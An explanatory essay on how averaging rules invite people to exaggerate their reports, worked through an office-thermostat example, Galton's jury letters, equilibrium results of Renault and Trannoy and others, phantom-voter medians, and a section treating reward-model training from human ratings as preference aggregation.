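# Exaggeration in decisions made by averaging, from votes to the ratings that train AI

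## Deciding by average: the setting and the terms

Groups often settle a number, such as a temperature, a grade, a grant or the share of a budget that goes to schools, by averaging the figures their members submit. The procedure is easy to explain, and every figure counts. But a member who cares about the result can usually pull it their way by submitting a more extreme figure than they believe in. Economists and social choice theorists (who study how groups turn individual preferences into one decision) have long known about this weakness. The same problem may arise in artificial intelligence, because companies train chatbots on the pooled judgements of many people.

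### An office thermostat

Suppose five people share an office with one thermostat, an example also used in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019). Each person sends the office manager a request between 15 and 30 degrees Celsius, and the manager sets the thermostat to the average. The five want 19, 20, 22, 23 and 24 degrees. If they all ask for what they want, the thermostat is set to 21.6, which is 2.4 degrees too cold for Marta, who wants 24. If she instead asks for 30, a temperature she would hate, and the others stay honest, the average rises to 22.8 and the office is only 1.2 degrees too cold for her.

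The manager is using the mean rule, under which the decision is the average of the numbers people report. A report is whatever number a person submits, so Marta's report was 30. Her peak is the outcome she likes best, 24 degrees. Calling it a peak means that outcomes further from 24 on the same side are worse for her. The theory applies even if she minds cold much more than heat. Her weight is her share of the average, here one fifth, and in general 1/n when n people count equally. The honest average is what the average would be if everyone reported their peak, which is 21.6 degrees in this office. Exaggeration means a report on the same side of the others' average as the person's peak, but more extreme. Marta exaggerated, because the other four requests average 21 degrees, her peak is above that, and her report is higher still.

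How far should she go? The other requests add up to 84, and a thermostat at 24 needs a total of 120, so she would have to ask for 36. The form stops at 30, which makes 30 her best response, the report that serves her best given what the others report. Jonas, who wants 22, needs less. With everyone else honest, a request of 24 puts the thermostat exactly where he wants it. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, give the general formula. For a person with peak p and weight w, when everyone else's weighted reports add up to S, the best response is

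(p − S) / w,

or the nearest end of the scale if that number falls outside it. The weight sits in the denominator, so a smaller say calls for a larger exaggeration. If the manager counted Marta's request twice, giving her a weight of one third, a request of 30 would bring the thermostat to exactly 24.

Marta's colleagues can do the same arithmetic. Suppose they all start with honest requests and then take turns revising them, each giving a best response to the others' current requests.

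| Who revises | Wants | New request | Thermostat then goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 24 | 30 | 22.8 |
| Piotr | 19 | 15 | 22.0 |
| Ines | 20 | 15 | 21.0 |
| Sam | 23 | 30 | 22.4 |
| Jonas | 22 | 20 | 22.0 |

After Jonas's turn, nobody can do better by changing their request. Piotr and Ines would like the office cooler but are already at the bottom of the scale, Marta and Sam would like it warmer but are already at the top, and Jonas has exactly what he wants. A set of reports is an equilibrium when everyone is giving a best response, and the resulting average is the equilibrium average, here 22 degrees. It is so close to the honest average partly by luck with the numbers in this example. Jonas's request of 20 looks moderate, but he actually wants 22. His best response was 24 when the others were honest and is 20 now that they exaggerate, although his preferred temperature never changed.

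The five also reached equilibrium without knowing one another's peaks. In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people who revise their reports one at a time need to see only the latest reports, and suggest that this may be how real groups gradually reach equilibrium.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Marta's first request of 30 shows that the mean rule is not strategyproof. If the manager had used the median, the middle request of the five, honest requests would have set the thermostat to 22, and it would have stayed there when Marta raised her request from 24 to 30.

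### Galton's cranks

The best-known complaint about averaging comes from the English statistician Francis Galton, in "One Vote, One Value", a letter that *Nature* printed on 28 February 1907. Galton considered a jury assessing damages and a committee or a society's council fixing a sum of money. He thought each member should have equal authority. Averaging defeats this because it gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a line Karl Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of his *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. A juror who names an absurd sum moves the award further than a juror who names a sensible one.

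Galton argued for the median mainly on democratic grounds, because a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. In a second letter, published in *Nature* on 28 March 1907, he added the practical reason that removing one value moves the median by only half a place in the ranking but may move the mean a great deal in a small group. He proposed that juries and councils adopt the median openly.

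Galton's crank may well believe that the absurd sum is right. The office case adds another problem to Galton's complaint, because the mean rule also gives sensible people like Marta a reason to write down what a crank would write.

Galton's own most famous data, however, make averaging look very good. At a livestock show in the west of England, visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and Galton borrowed the cards, 787 of them usable. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the archive, corrected some slips in the published figures and found that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds. The median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the mean was exactly 1,197.

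The ox contest does not contradict the thermostat example, because its prizes went to the people whose own guesses came closest. A competitor who wanted to win had to write down what he believed, and nobody stood to gain by moving the average. Marta gets no prize for accuracy and has to sit in whatever temperature comes out. Much of the statistical case for averaging assumes conditions like those of the ox contest. Louis and colleagues point out that, for estimators in general, statisticians normally assume that the process producing the data does not depend on how the data will be combined. This is true of thermometers, which give the same readings whether someone plans to take their mean or their median, but it may not be true of people with a stake in the answer.

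### Where averages decide

Li and colleagues list performance reviews in companies and universities, referees' scores for academic papers, and students' ratings of their teachers. Institutions combine nearly all of these by taking the mean. Engineers who assess risks often average several experts' estimates with equal weights, and congressional committees settle figures such as a tax rate by splitting the difference. In figure skating, officials drop the highest and lowest marks and average the rest.

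Some taxes work the same way. Renault and Trannoy describe several, as the law stood in 2003. French companies had to pay a training tax but could choose which school or programme received it. Households in Ontario and Saskatchewan decided whether their property tax went to the public school board or to a separate one, and taxpayers in Spain and Italy could direct a small, capped part of their income tax to the Catholic Church. When there are two possible uses, a taxpayer's report is the fraction of their own tax that they send to the first use, and their weight is their share of all the tax paid. The fraction of the total that goes to the first use is then the weighted average of the reports.

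Li and colleagues think that many who use the mean know it encourages exaggeration and accept this for the sake of its advantages. If the harm to each person grows with the square of their distance from the outcome, the average of honest views does the least total harm. The mean is also easy to understand, and it lets outliers influence the result, which some designers want. This last property is why Renault and Trannoy are interested in the rule. Imagine a town in which 60 per cent of the taxpayers care only about Hebrew schools and 40 per cent only about Arabic schools. A majority vote on how to divide the money, which follows the median taxpayer, gives everything to the Hebrew schools, while the mean rule with equal weights divides it 60 to 40. Exaggeration makes no difference in that town, since everyone's true view is already at an end of the scale, but it does matter where opinions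 lie in between.

### Ratings that train AI

Companies that build chatbots also pool human judgements, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). People called raters each see a prompt and two possible answers and pick the better one. Engineers use the choices of many raters to fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer, so that the chosen answers tend to outscore the rejected ones. The standard fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B rises smoothly with the difference in their scores. The engineers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Fitting the scores is a kind of measurement if raters agree apart from occasional slips. But when they disagree about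 what a good answer is, a single set of scores has to stand for all of them, and fitting becomes what Halpern and colleagues call "a form of preference aggregation", as a vote is. *Differential Voting* (2026) takes the same view and adds that the engineers' choice of loss function (the formula for how badly the scores fit the choices) determines which voting principle they in effect apply.

Because pooled feedback resembles a vote, raters might misreport their preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) design rules for combining preferences on the assumption that participants may misstate theirs to pull a model's behaviour their way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) goes further and treats raters as strategic as soon as they understand how the engineers combine their answers.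 That is a claim about incentives, and raters may not care enough to act on them. The comparison with the thermostat is also imperfect, because a rater who picks one of two answers submits no number, so it isn't obvious what exaggerating would mean.

### The argument

The office case generalises into an argument with five premises.

1. The outcome is an average. Any change in a person's report moves it, by the size of the change times the person's weight.
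2. People care about the outcome. They want it as near to their peak as possible, and the report is only a means to that.
3. The scale is bounded. A form, a budget or a rule fixes a highest and a lowest report. Without limits Marta would ask for 36 degrees, Piotr would reply with a figure far below zero, and the requests would never settle.
4. People know which side of the likely outcome they are on. Marta can do without her colleagues' exact requests as long as she is confident that the thermostat will end up below 24 whatever she asks for.
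5. Exaggeration is free. Writing 30 takes no more effort than writing 24, nobody punishes it, and Marta doesn't mind that it is untrue. Renault and Trannoy build this into their model when they assume that voting involves no costs.

If all five premises hold, nearly everyone reports an extreme. A person whose peak lies above the outcome gains by raising their report, up to the top of the scale, and a person whose peak lies below it gains by lowering theirs, down to the bottom. Only someone whose peak matches the outcome exactly, like Jonas, has a reason to stop in between. None of the premises depends on the size of the group. In an office of five thousand, Marta's switch from 24 to 30 would warm the room by about a thousandth of a degree. She could not feel the difference, but she would still gain slightly and lose nothing, so the argument implies that she should ask for 30 there too.

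## Why a smaller say leads to a larger exaggeration

In the office of five, each person can move the thermostat by at most three degrees, which is the form's fifteen-degree range times a weight of one fifth. In an office of five thousand, each person can move it by at most three thousandths of a degree. This limit is why people exaggerate under the mean rule. It is easiest to work with on a scale from 0 to 1, where 15 degrees becomes 0, 30 degrees becomes 1, and Marta's peak of 24 degrees becomes 0.6.

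With p, w and S as before, a person who reports r produces the outcome S + wr. Since r must lie between 0 and 1, the person can only choose outcomes between S and S + w. Their best response depends on where their peak lies relative to that range.

- If p is below S, the outcome is too high for them even when they report 0, so they should report 0.
- If p is above S + w, the outcome is too low for them even when they report 1, so they should report 1.
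- If p lies inside the window, they can get exactly what they want by solving S + wr = p, which gives the familiar r = (p − S) / w.

Renault and Trannoy (2011) go through the same cases in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* and point out that other people's choices matter only through the single number S.

Dividing by a small weight magnifies small differences of opinion. Suppose two people face the same S and their peaks differ by 0.01. With a weight of one fifth each, their best responses differ by at most 0.05. With a weight of one hundredth each, they can differ by 1, the whole length of the scale.

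Giving everyone's request less weight also increases exaggeration, because each person needs a more extreme request to have the same effect. Suppose the manager, tired of extreme requests, decides that the average request will count for only half and a building standard of 21 degrees for the other half. Li and colleagues allow for a fixed background term like this in their model. The standard joins S in the formula, and each person's weight drops from one fifth to one tenth. If the others are honest, the best request for Jonas, who wants 22 degrees, rises from 24 to 29. Marta would need to request 51 degrees, up from 36.

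### At most one moderate report

Li and colleagues prove that if all peaks differ, at most one person in an equilibrium reports a number strictly inside the scale, and that if someone does, the outcome equals that person's peak.

1. Take any equilibrium, call its outcome y, and pick someone whose report lies strictly between 0 and 1. This person has room to move both ways.
2. If their peak were above y, a slightly higher report would bring the outcome closer to it. They would gain, and in an equilibrium nobody can gain by changing their report.
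3. If their peak were below y, a slightly lower report would help them in the same way. So their peak must be exactly y.
4. If two people reported inside the scale, both would have their peak at y. Since all peaks differ, there can be only one.

Everybody else reports 1 if their peak is above y and 0 if it is below.

Renault and Trannoy proved much of this in 2003. They showed that the mean rule always has an equilibrium, that every equilibrium leads to the same outcome, and that only people whose peak is exactly at a certain cut-off may report anything other than an extreme. Li and colleagues do not cite them and prove the theorem differently. The older proof is more general in one respect, since it covers any preferences with a single peak, whereas the newer paper assumes that a person's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their peak. That assumption is useful for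 the results below on revising reports and on private information.

There need not be a moderate person. One of Renault and Trannoy's examples has four voters with equal weights and peaks at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In equilibrium the lower two report 0, the upper two report 1, the outcome is 0.5, and nobody gets their peak. Jonas, who requests 20 degrees, is a moderate person. Li and colleagues call such a person the "lucky winner", though even the winner generally has to misreport to get their peak.

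The condition that all peaks differ matters in practice because people like round numbers, so many of them may share a peak. Imagine a town of 1,000 voters in which 350 want 0.3, 300 want 0.5 and 350 want 0.7. In one equilibrium, the first group reports 0, the last group reports 1 and the middle group truthfully reports 0.5. Half of the middle group could instead report 0 and the other half 1, with the same outcome. So a large group of moderates can report honestly in equilibrium, but only if they all want exactly the outcome of the vote.

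The people in the office would not all agree to stop exaggerating. Honest requests would cool the room from 22 to 21.6 degrees, which would please Piotr and Ines, but Marta, Sam and Jonas would refuse. Renault and Trannoy note that no set of people, however large, can change their equilibrium reports together in a way that benefits them all, and they credit the argument to Bilodeau's 1994 study of earmarked taxes. People who all gain from a higher outcome must have peaks above the present one, so they are already reporting 1, the maximum, while a set drawn from both sides of the present outcome cannot agree on which way to move it.

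### Why revising one at a time leads to equilibrium

When the five colleagues took turns revising their requests, they settled after one round. Li and colleagues explain why this was no accident. They construct a single number that falls every time anyone makes a selfish improvement. Game theorists call a formula with this property a potential function. For the mean rule it is

Φ = y² − 2(w₁p₁r₁ + w₂p₂r₂ + … + wₙpₙrₙ),

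where y is the outcome and each w, p and r is one person's weight, peak and report.

To see that it works, write out one person's loss: (y − p)² = y² − 2py + p². Suppose this person alone changes their report, by an amount d, so that y changes by wd. The middle term of their loss then changes by −2pwd, and the last term stays the same. In Φ, the y² changes by the same amount as it does in the loss. Of the products in the bracket only this person's own changes, and after the multiplication by −2 that change is also −2pwd. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in the person's own loss, whoever the person is. The office's first round of revisions, measured in degrees, looks like this:

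| Who revises | Their loss before | Their loss after | Change | Φ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (honest start) | | | | −473.44 |
| Marta | 5.76 | 1.44 | −4.32 | −477.76 |
| Piotr | 14.44 | 9.00 | −5.44 | −483.20 |
| Ines | 4.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 | −486.20 |
| Sam | 4.00 | 0.36 | −3.64 | −489.84 |
| Jonas | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −490.00 |

Since the scale has two ends, Φ has a lowest value and cannot fall forever. It is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has no separate hollow where the revisions could get stuck. Li and colleagues show that the lowest points of Φ are exactly the equilibria and that, under standard conditions, best responses made one at a time lead to an equilibrium from any starting point.

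Φ can fall even as the office as a whole becomes worse off. Every step in the table helped the person who took it, but the sum of the five losses rose from 17.2 at the honest average to 18 at the end. When Marta raised her request, for instance, Piotr went from 2.6 to 3.8 degrees too warm, and the change she caused in Φ does not include his loss.

A person revising their report doesn't need to know the others' peaks or see their individual requests, because S is the latest average minus the person's own weighted report. Marta could read 21.6 off the thermostat, subtract a fifth of her own request of 24, and use the result, S = 16.8, in the formula.

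Taking turns still matters, especially in a large group. Suppose a hundred people with evenly spaced peaks all report 0 at first, then all revise at once in each round. Nearly everyone finds the average of 0 too low and jumps to 1. The average is then close to 1, so nearly all jump back to 0. The swings shrink so slowly that the group needs about a hundred rounds to settle. This can't happen in a committee whose members revise in turn, but it may happen in an online poll that shows a running average to thousands of people at once.

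### When people know only their own peak

In most votes, people report once and at the same time. They know what they want but have at best a rough idea of what others want. Game theorists model this as a Bayesian game, in which each person has a probability distribution over the others' peaks and everyone knows these distributions.

S is now uncertain. But with a squared loss, a person's expected loss splits neatly into two parts, the squared distance between their peak and the expected outcome, and the variance of S. Their own report has no effect on the variance. They can therefore use the old formula with the expected value of S in place of S itself:

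r = (p − expected S) / w,

or the nearest end of the scale if the result falls outside it. Li and colleagues show that every equilibrium of this game consists of such strategies. Plotted against a person's peak, the report stays at 0, then climbs in a straight line with slope 1/w, and then stays at 1. They call the shape a ramp. The climb takes up a stretch of the scale only w wide, so as the weight falls the ramp gets steeper and narrower at once.

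The case in which every peak from 0 to 1 is equally likely has a complete solution. The expected reports then average one half, and with equal weights of 1/n, a person whose peak p is on the ramp reports n(p − 1/2) + 1/2. The ramp covers 1/n of all possible peaks, and the remaining 1 − 1/n lead to a report of 0 or 1.

| Group size | Where the ramp lies | Peaks that lead to 0 or 1 | Report if the peak is 0.501 | Report if the peak is 0.52 |
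|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 80% | 0.505 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 99% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4999995 to 0.5000005 | 99.9999% | 1 | 1 |

Someone with a peak of 0.501 is almost as moderate as possible. They report almost exactly what they think in a group of five, but in a group of a million they report 1. Someone whose peak is 0.95 also reports 1 in the larger group, so nobody reading the ballots could tell the two apart.

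The number of people on the ramp averages exactly one at every group size, since each of the n people has a 1/n chance of being there. The theorem about known peaks also gives a limit of one, but here that limit holds only on average. People who cannot see one another's peaks cannot coordinate on who will be the moderate, so in about a quarter of votes two or more of them are on the ramp.

Renault and Trannoy had already reached the same conclusion for large groups, without assuming a squared loss, in *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population* (2005). In their model each voter has two cut-offs, reporting 0 below the lower one and 1 above the upper one. As the largest weight in the group shrinks to zero, each voter's two cut-offs converge, and so do the cut-offs of different voters, until everyone switches at practically the same point. They explain that a person with a large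 weight may want to fine-tune the outcome, while a person with a tiny weight does better either to leave it alone or to try to move it as far as possible. They also find that in a large group the outcome ends up where it would if everyone knew everyone's peak.

### How little a person needs to know

Under the mean rule, strategic voting gets easier as a group grows, even though there are more people to keep track of. In the office of five, Marta, whose peak is 0.6, reports 1 if she expects the other requests to average less than 0.5, and 0 if she expects more than 0.75. Between those values she has to calculate what to report. In a group of 100, she has to calculate only if she expects an average between about 0.596 and 0.606, and in a group of a million that range is about one millionth wide. For practical purposes, she then only has to decide whether she expects the outcome to be below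 or above what she wants.

She doesn't even need to know which side of her peak the result will fall on. Suppose she thinks a large group is equally likely to end up at 0.4 or 0.7. The expected outcome is 0.55, which is below her peak, so her best response is 1. Half the time this will push the result further from what she wants. It is still her best choice, because 0.4 is further from her peak than 0.7 is, and a push toward her peak from 0.4 helps her more than a push away from it at 0.7 hurts her.

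Both Bayesian models make the questionable assumption that peaks are independent, so that a person's own wishes tell them nothing about anyone else's. Someone who finds an office cold has some reason to think that others find it cold too. In *Communication for Public Goods*, Kawamura (2008) works out a case in which nobody knows where the group's opinions lie and each person's own peak is a clue. A person with peak p expects the others' peaks to average 1/4 + p/2. If the others are honest, the best response has a slope of (n + 1)/2, compared with n for independent peaks. In a group of 100, the slope is 50.5, which is still very steep.

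To generalise the calculation, suppose that for each unit by which a person's own peak is higher, they expect the others' average report to be b units higher. The slope is then n − (n − 1)b, which is n when b = 0, Kawamura's figure when b = 1/2, and 1 when b = 1. A person who is convinced that everyone else wants exactly what they want has nothing to correct and can tell the truth. If b is below 1, the slope increases with the size of the group. At b = 0.9 and n = 1,000, it is still about 101.

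Whoever collects the reports could try to correct for exaggeration, for example by reading a request for 30 degrees as a wish for about 25. Kawamura studies this too, with independent peaks that are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. People may send any message they like, and a well-meaning decision maker works out what each message probably means, then picks the outcome that does the least total harm. With two or more people, fully honest messages are never an equilibrium, because if the decision maker took them at face value, each would count for only 1/n and everyone would start to exaggerate again. Coarse messages, each of which stands for a range of peaks, can be an equilibrium.

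When five people answer a questionnaire with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", Kawamura's formulas imply that about 47 per cent of possible peaks lead to the first option and another 47 per cent to the last. The two milder options get under 3 per cent each, and "neutral" gets about 0.3 per cent. Discounting the strong answers doesn't recover the information people left out of them. As the group grows, even the richest possible set of messages comes close to a choice between two, and with only two messages nobody can exaggerate.

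### People who just want more, and votes on several scales

So far everyone has had a peak, but some people want as much as they can get, such as a cyclist who would welcome any increase in the share of the road budget that goes to cycle lanes. Li and colleagues cover them with a variant in which a person's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the outcome. Each unit added to the cyclist's report then helps by the same amount, so the top of the scale is the best report whatever anybody else does. The cyclist doesn't have to predict the outcome, and the argument no longer depends on the premise that people know which side of it they are on.

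In one sense the cyclist is being honest, since the outcome they like best really is at the end of the scale. But a person who would mildly prefer more cycle lanes and a person who cares about little else both write down the maximum. If the organisers meant the scale to record how strongly people feel, they learn only which direction each person favours.

The linear case also helps explain the large groups above. A person with weight w can move the outcome only within a window w wide, and when w is small, almost any smooth payoff curve is nearly straight across that window. So a voter among a million, even one whose payoff has a peak, faces nearly the same choice as the cyclist, except that the voter still has to judge which way the line slopes.

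Many votes involve more than one number. The office might also average requests for the brightness of the lights. Li and colleagues show that the problem splits into one game per question if people may answer each question freely and their loss is the sum of the squared distances on the separate questions. Any combination of equilibria from these games is then an equilibrium of the whole vote, and every equilibrium of the whole vote is such a combination. Jonas may get his way on the temperature while Ines gets hers on the lights. With a million voters, ten questions and no two people sharing a peak on any question, at most ten of the ten million equilibrium reports lie strictly between the ends of the scale.

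The split fails when the answers constrain one another, as when people divide a budget and the shares must add up to 100 per cent. The theorem still holds in that at most one person proposes a division strictly inside the permitted set, but this is now a weaker statement, because a proposal on the edge can look fairly moderate. An example is one that gives nothing to the parks and divides the rest evenly between schools and roads. Extreme proposals are still the theoretical prediction for such budgets, and Puppe and Rollmann (2021) use that prediction as the starting point for a laboratory experiment in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*.

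Elections can have the same structure. Some political economists treat policy as a compromise between party platforms, with each platform's weight depending on the party's votes. Renault and Trannoy remark that this is formally close to average voting. A voter in such a system can exaggerate by voting for a party more extreme than they are. In *Extreme Voting under Proportional Representation*, De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni (2005) study proportional representation with several policy dimensions. They find that in a large electorate, under some assumptions about preferences, voters in any equilibrium support essentially only the extreme parties.

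## Where the average ends up when everyone exaggerates

Exaggeration moved the office thermostat from 21.6 to 22 degrees, a small change considering that four of the five requests ended up at 15 or 30. There is a quick way to find the 22 without going through the rounds of revisions. List the five peaks together with the four temperatures that divide the form's range into fifths, which are 18, 21, 24 and 27 degrees:

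18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 24, 27

The middle number is the equilibrium average, and Renault and Trannoy proved that this holds for any group. If n people have equal weights and the scale runs from 0 to 1, the equilibrium average is the median of their n peaks and the n − 1 fixed points 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n.

### Why the formula works

When all peaks differ, the k people whose peaks are above the equilibrium average y all report 1. If everyone else's peak is below y, they all report 0, so y equals k/n, which is one of the fixed points. There are n − k peaks and k − 1 fixed points below y, and k peaks and n − 1 − k fixed points above it. That makes n − 1 numbers on each side, so y is the median of the peaks and fixed points combined.

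If a moderate person like Jonas has a peak of exactly y, the average falls between k/n and (k + 1)/n. There are now n − 1 − k peaks and k fixed points below y, and k peaks and n − 1 − k fixed points above it, so y is in the middle again.

A group can't have two different equilibrium averages. Suppose the office could settle at either 22 or 23 degrees. Anyone who asks for more than 15 in the 23-degree equilibrium must have a peak of at least 23, so they would ask for 30 in the 22-degree equilibrium. Nobody's request is therefore higher in the 23-degree equilibrium than in the 22-degree one, so the average can't be higher either.

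With unequal weights, running totals of the weights, added in order from the person with the highest peak to the person with the lowest, replace the evenly spaced points. If the manager counts Marta's request twice, the four points are 20, 22.5, 25 and 27.5 degrees, and the thermostat settles at 22.5. If he counts Piotr's twice instead, the points are 17.5, 20, 22.5 and 25, and it settles at 22. Because the points depend on who wants what, the manager cannot write them down in advance.

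### Phantom voters

Economists call fixed points like these phantom voters, because they enter the median as if extra people had cast them. They come from a much older paper, Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), which studied rules that ask each person only for their peak. Moulin showed that any such rule that is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and is efficient (no other outcome would suit some people better and nobody worse) must take the median of the voters' peaks and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters.

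The positions of the phantoms determine the rule. Putting half of them at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median, and putting them all at 1 gives the highest report. If they are all at one half, the outcome is one half unless every report is on the same side of it. Exaggerating doesn't help under any of these rules, because someone whose peak is above the outcome can change it only by reporting a number below it, which moves the outcome further from their peak.

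So when people exaggerate under the mean rule, the result is the same as if they had answered honestly under one of Moulin's strategyproof rules. The office manager could announce that he will set the thermostat to the median of nine numbers, the five requests plus 18, 21, 24 and 27. Everyone could then ask for the temperature they want, Jonas would not have to work out that he should write 20, and the thermostat would still be set to 22.

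Some other formulas lead to the same equilibrium outcome as the mean, though the reports may differ. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2021) proves this for every formula that meets three conditions. Small changes in the reports must lead to small changes in the outcome, the outcome must rise whenever someone raises their report, and if s of the n people report the same number, the outcome must be within 1 − s/n of that number.

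None of Moulin's strategyproof rules guarantees an outcome closer to the honest average than the mean rule does when everyone exaggerates. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) cites a result by Caragiannis and colleagues that, of all the ways to place the phantoms, even spacing keeps the outcome closest to the honest average in the worst case. Even spacing gives the same outcome as the equilibrium of the mean rule. A strategyproof rule would still spare people the guessing and leave the organisers with honest reports.

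### A headcount

In a large group the formula becomes simpler. Let F(y) be the share of people with peaks at or below y. Nearly everyone reports 0 or 1, so the average is just the share of people who report 1, and those are the people who want more than the outcome. The equilibrium average y* therefore satisfies

y* = 1 − F(y*).

When everyone exaggerates in a large vote on a scale from 0 to 1, the average settles at the one point that equals the share of voters who want a higher outcome. If it settles at 0.4, for example, 40 per cent of the voters want more than 0.4. Renault and Trannoy show that if voters' peaks are random draws from a fixed distribution, the equilibrium average converges to this point as the group grows. When voters have different weights, the share is of the total weight instead of the number of voters.

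All three possible outcomes can be compared on a graph of the share of people who want more than y, plotted against y. The curve falls from 1 to 0. The equilibrium average is the value of y where the curve meets the rising diagonal, the median peak is the value of y where the curve has fallen to one half, and the honest average is the area under the curve.

Suppose a town votes on what share of its road budget should go to cycle lanes, and the fraction of voters who want less than y is F(y) = √y. A quarter of them want less than 0.0625 and half want less than 0.25, which is the median peak, but a tenth want more than 0.81. The honest average is the area under 1 − √y, which is 1/3. The equilibrium average y* is the solution to y = 1 − √y. Writing s for √y gives s² + s − 1 = 0, so s is about 0.618 and y* is about 0.382.

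Exaggeration raises the outcome here because the people who want more have more room to exaggerate. The 61.8 per cent of voters below the outcome have an average peak of 0.127, and by reporting 0 they lower the town's average by 0.079. The 38.2 per cent above it have an average peak of 0.667, and by reporting 1 they raise the town's average by 0.127. Overall, the average rises from 0.333 to 0.382. Renault and Trannoy prove that exaggeration raises the outcome whenever peaks become steadily rarer from the bottom of the scale to the top, and lowers it when they become steadily more common.

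### How far from the honest average

Renault and Trannoy show that, however opinions are distributed, if the honest average on a scale from 0 to 1 is m, the equilibrium average of a large group must lie between 1 − √(1 − m) and √m. The argument uses only the share of people whose opinions lie above the equilibrium average.

- A share y* of the voters have peaks of y* or more. Even if all the others want 0, the honest average is at least y* times y*. So m ≥ y*², which means that y* is at most √m.
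- The same voters have peaks of at most 1, and the others have peaks of at most y*. So m ≤ y* + (1 − y*)y*. The right-hand side equals 1 − (1 − y*)², which means that y* is at least 1 − √(1 − m).

They also work out the corresponding limits for the median peak, which is the outcome of majority rule.

| Honest average | Equilibrium average lies between | Median peak lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 and 0.32 | 0 and 0.2 |
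| 0.25 | 0.13 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 and 0.71 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.87 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 and 0.95 | 0.8 and 1 |

If the honest average is 0.5, exaggeration can't move the outcome under the mean rule below 0.29 or above 0.71, whereas the median could be anywhere. The range of possible outcomes under the mean rule fits inside the range of possible medians as long as the honest average is between 0.25 and 0.75.

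Renault and Trannoy's bounds allow exaggeration to shift the average by as much as 0.25, although their introduction gives the maximum as 0.21. The shift reaches 0.25 when half the voters want 0.5 and the other half want 0. The honest average is then 0.25, but in equilibrium the supporters of 0.5 all report 1, which raises the average to 0.5. The median can be almost twice as far from the honest average. If slightly more than half the voters want 0 and the rest want 1, the median is 0 and the honest average is almost 0.5.

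The mean rule looks worse near the ends of the scale, because voters whose preferred outcome is nearer the middle become very powerful. Two towns could both have an honest average of 0.1. In the first, 10 per cent of the voters want 1 and the rest want 0. Nobody has room to exaggerate, so the outcome is 0.1. In the second, about 32 per cent want 0.32 and the rest want 0. Those who want 0.32 can raise their reports to 1, which makes the outcome 0.32. Renault and Trannoy suggest limiting this power with a cap on reports, as Spain and Italy do for their church taxes. But a cap also rules out any outcome above it, even one that every voter wants.

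These ranges cover every possible distribution of opinions. For a particular distribution, the median may be closer to the honest average than the equilibrium average is, even when the honest average is between 1/4 and 3/4. In an example from Renault and Trannoy, 60 per cent of the voters have peaks spaced evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40 per cent all want 0.4. The honest average is 0.28 and the median is 0.33. The 40 per cent who want 0.4 can get it by reporting 1, since everyone else wants less and reports 0. The equilibrium average is therefore 0.4, more than twice as far from the honest average as the median is. In the cycle-lane vote, the equilibrium average was closer than the median, so an organiser who wants to approximate the honest average needs some idea of how opinions are distributed before choosing between the mean rule and the median.

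### When averaging helps a minority

Renault and Trannoy's main argument for the mean rule is that it can protect minorities. They define a minority as a group whose peaks all lie on one side of the median. They count the group as protected if switching from majority rule to the mean rule moves the outcome towards the group's own median peak without going past it. With no cap on reports, this is sure to happen if the minority's share of the total weight lies between the majority outcome and the minority's median peak.

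For example, suppose majority rule would give 0.1, and 30 per cent of the voters form a minority whose median peak is 0.8. If the average were 0.1 or less, everyone in the minority would want more and report 1, and those reports alone would bring the average to 0.3. The equilibrium average must therefore be above 0.1. The condition is easiest to meet when the majority outcome is close to 0, which is also when majority rule is worst for this minority.

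Renault and Trannoy apply the condition to the European Community's 1992 dispute over structural funds, which mostly benefited its poorer regions. Five of the twelve member states stood to gain from larger funds, and they held 31 of the 76 votes in the Council. If reports could range from 0 to 1 per cent of the Community's GDP, the predicted outcome would be 0.408 per cent. The governments actually agreed on about 0.4 per cent, and Renault and Trannoy see this as support for the idea that averaging can stand in for a negotiated compromise. The match is weak evidence, though, because they admit that they have no clear basis for choosing an upper limit, and a limit of 2 per cent would have doubled the prediction if the five states wanted that much. They also had to assume which governments wanted more than the agreed amount and which wanted less.

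Even when everyone counts equally, averaging doesn't help every minority. The equilibrium average is the median of a list that combines the voters' peaks with evenly spaced phantoms, so it lies between the medians of those two groups. The phantoms' median is one half (or very close to it in a large group), so averaging moves the outcome from the median peak, which majority rule would choose, towards the middle of the scale. This helps a minority that wants the outcome to move that way and can hurt one that wants it to move further out. Suppose 80 per cent of a town have peaks spaced evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, and 20 per cent want 1. Majority rule gives 0.75 and the mean rule gives 0.667, which is further from what the minority wants.

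Unequal weights can hurt a minority too. In Ontario's school tax, each household's weight was its share of the property tax. Catholics were poorer than average, so their share of the weight was smaller than their share of the population. Renault and Trannoy conclude that the system may have given Catholic schools less than a majority vote would have. They think this is unlikely if most voters wanted to give those schools almost nothing.

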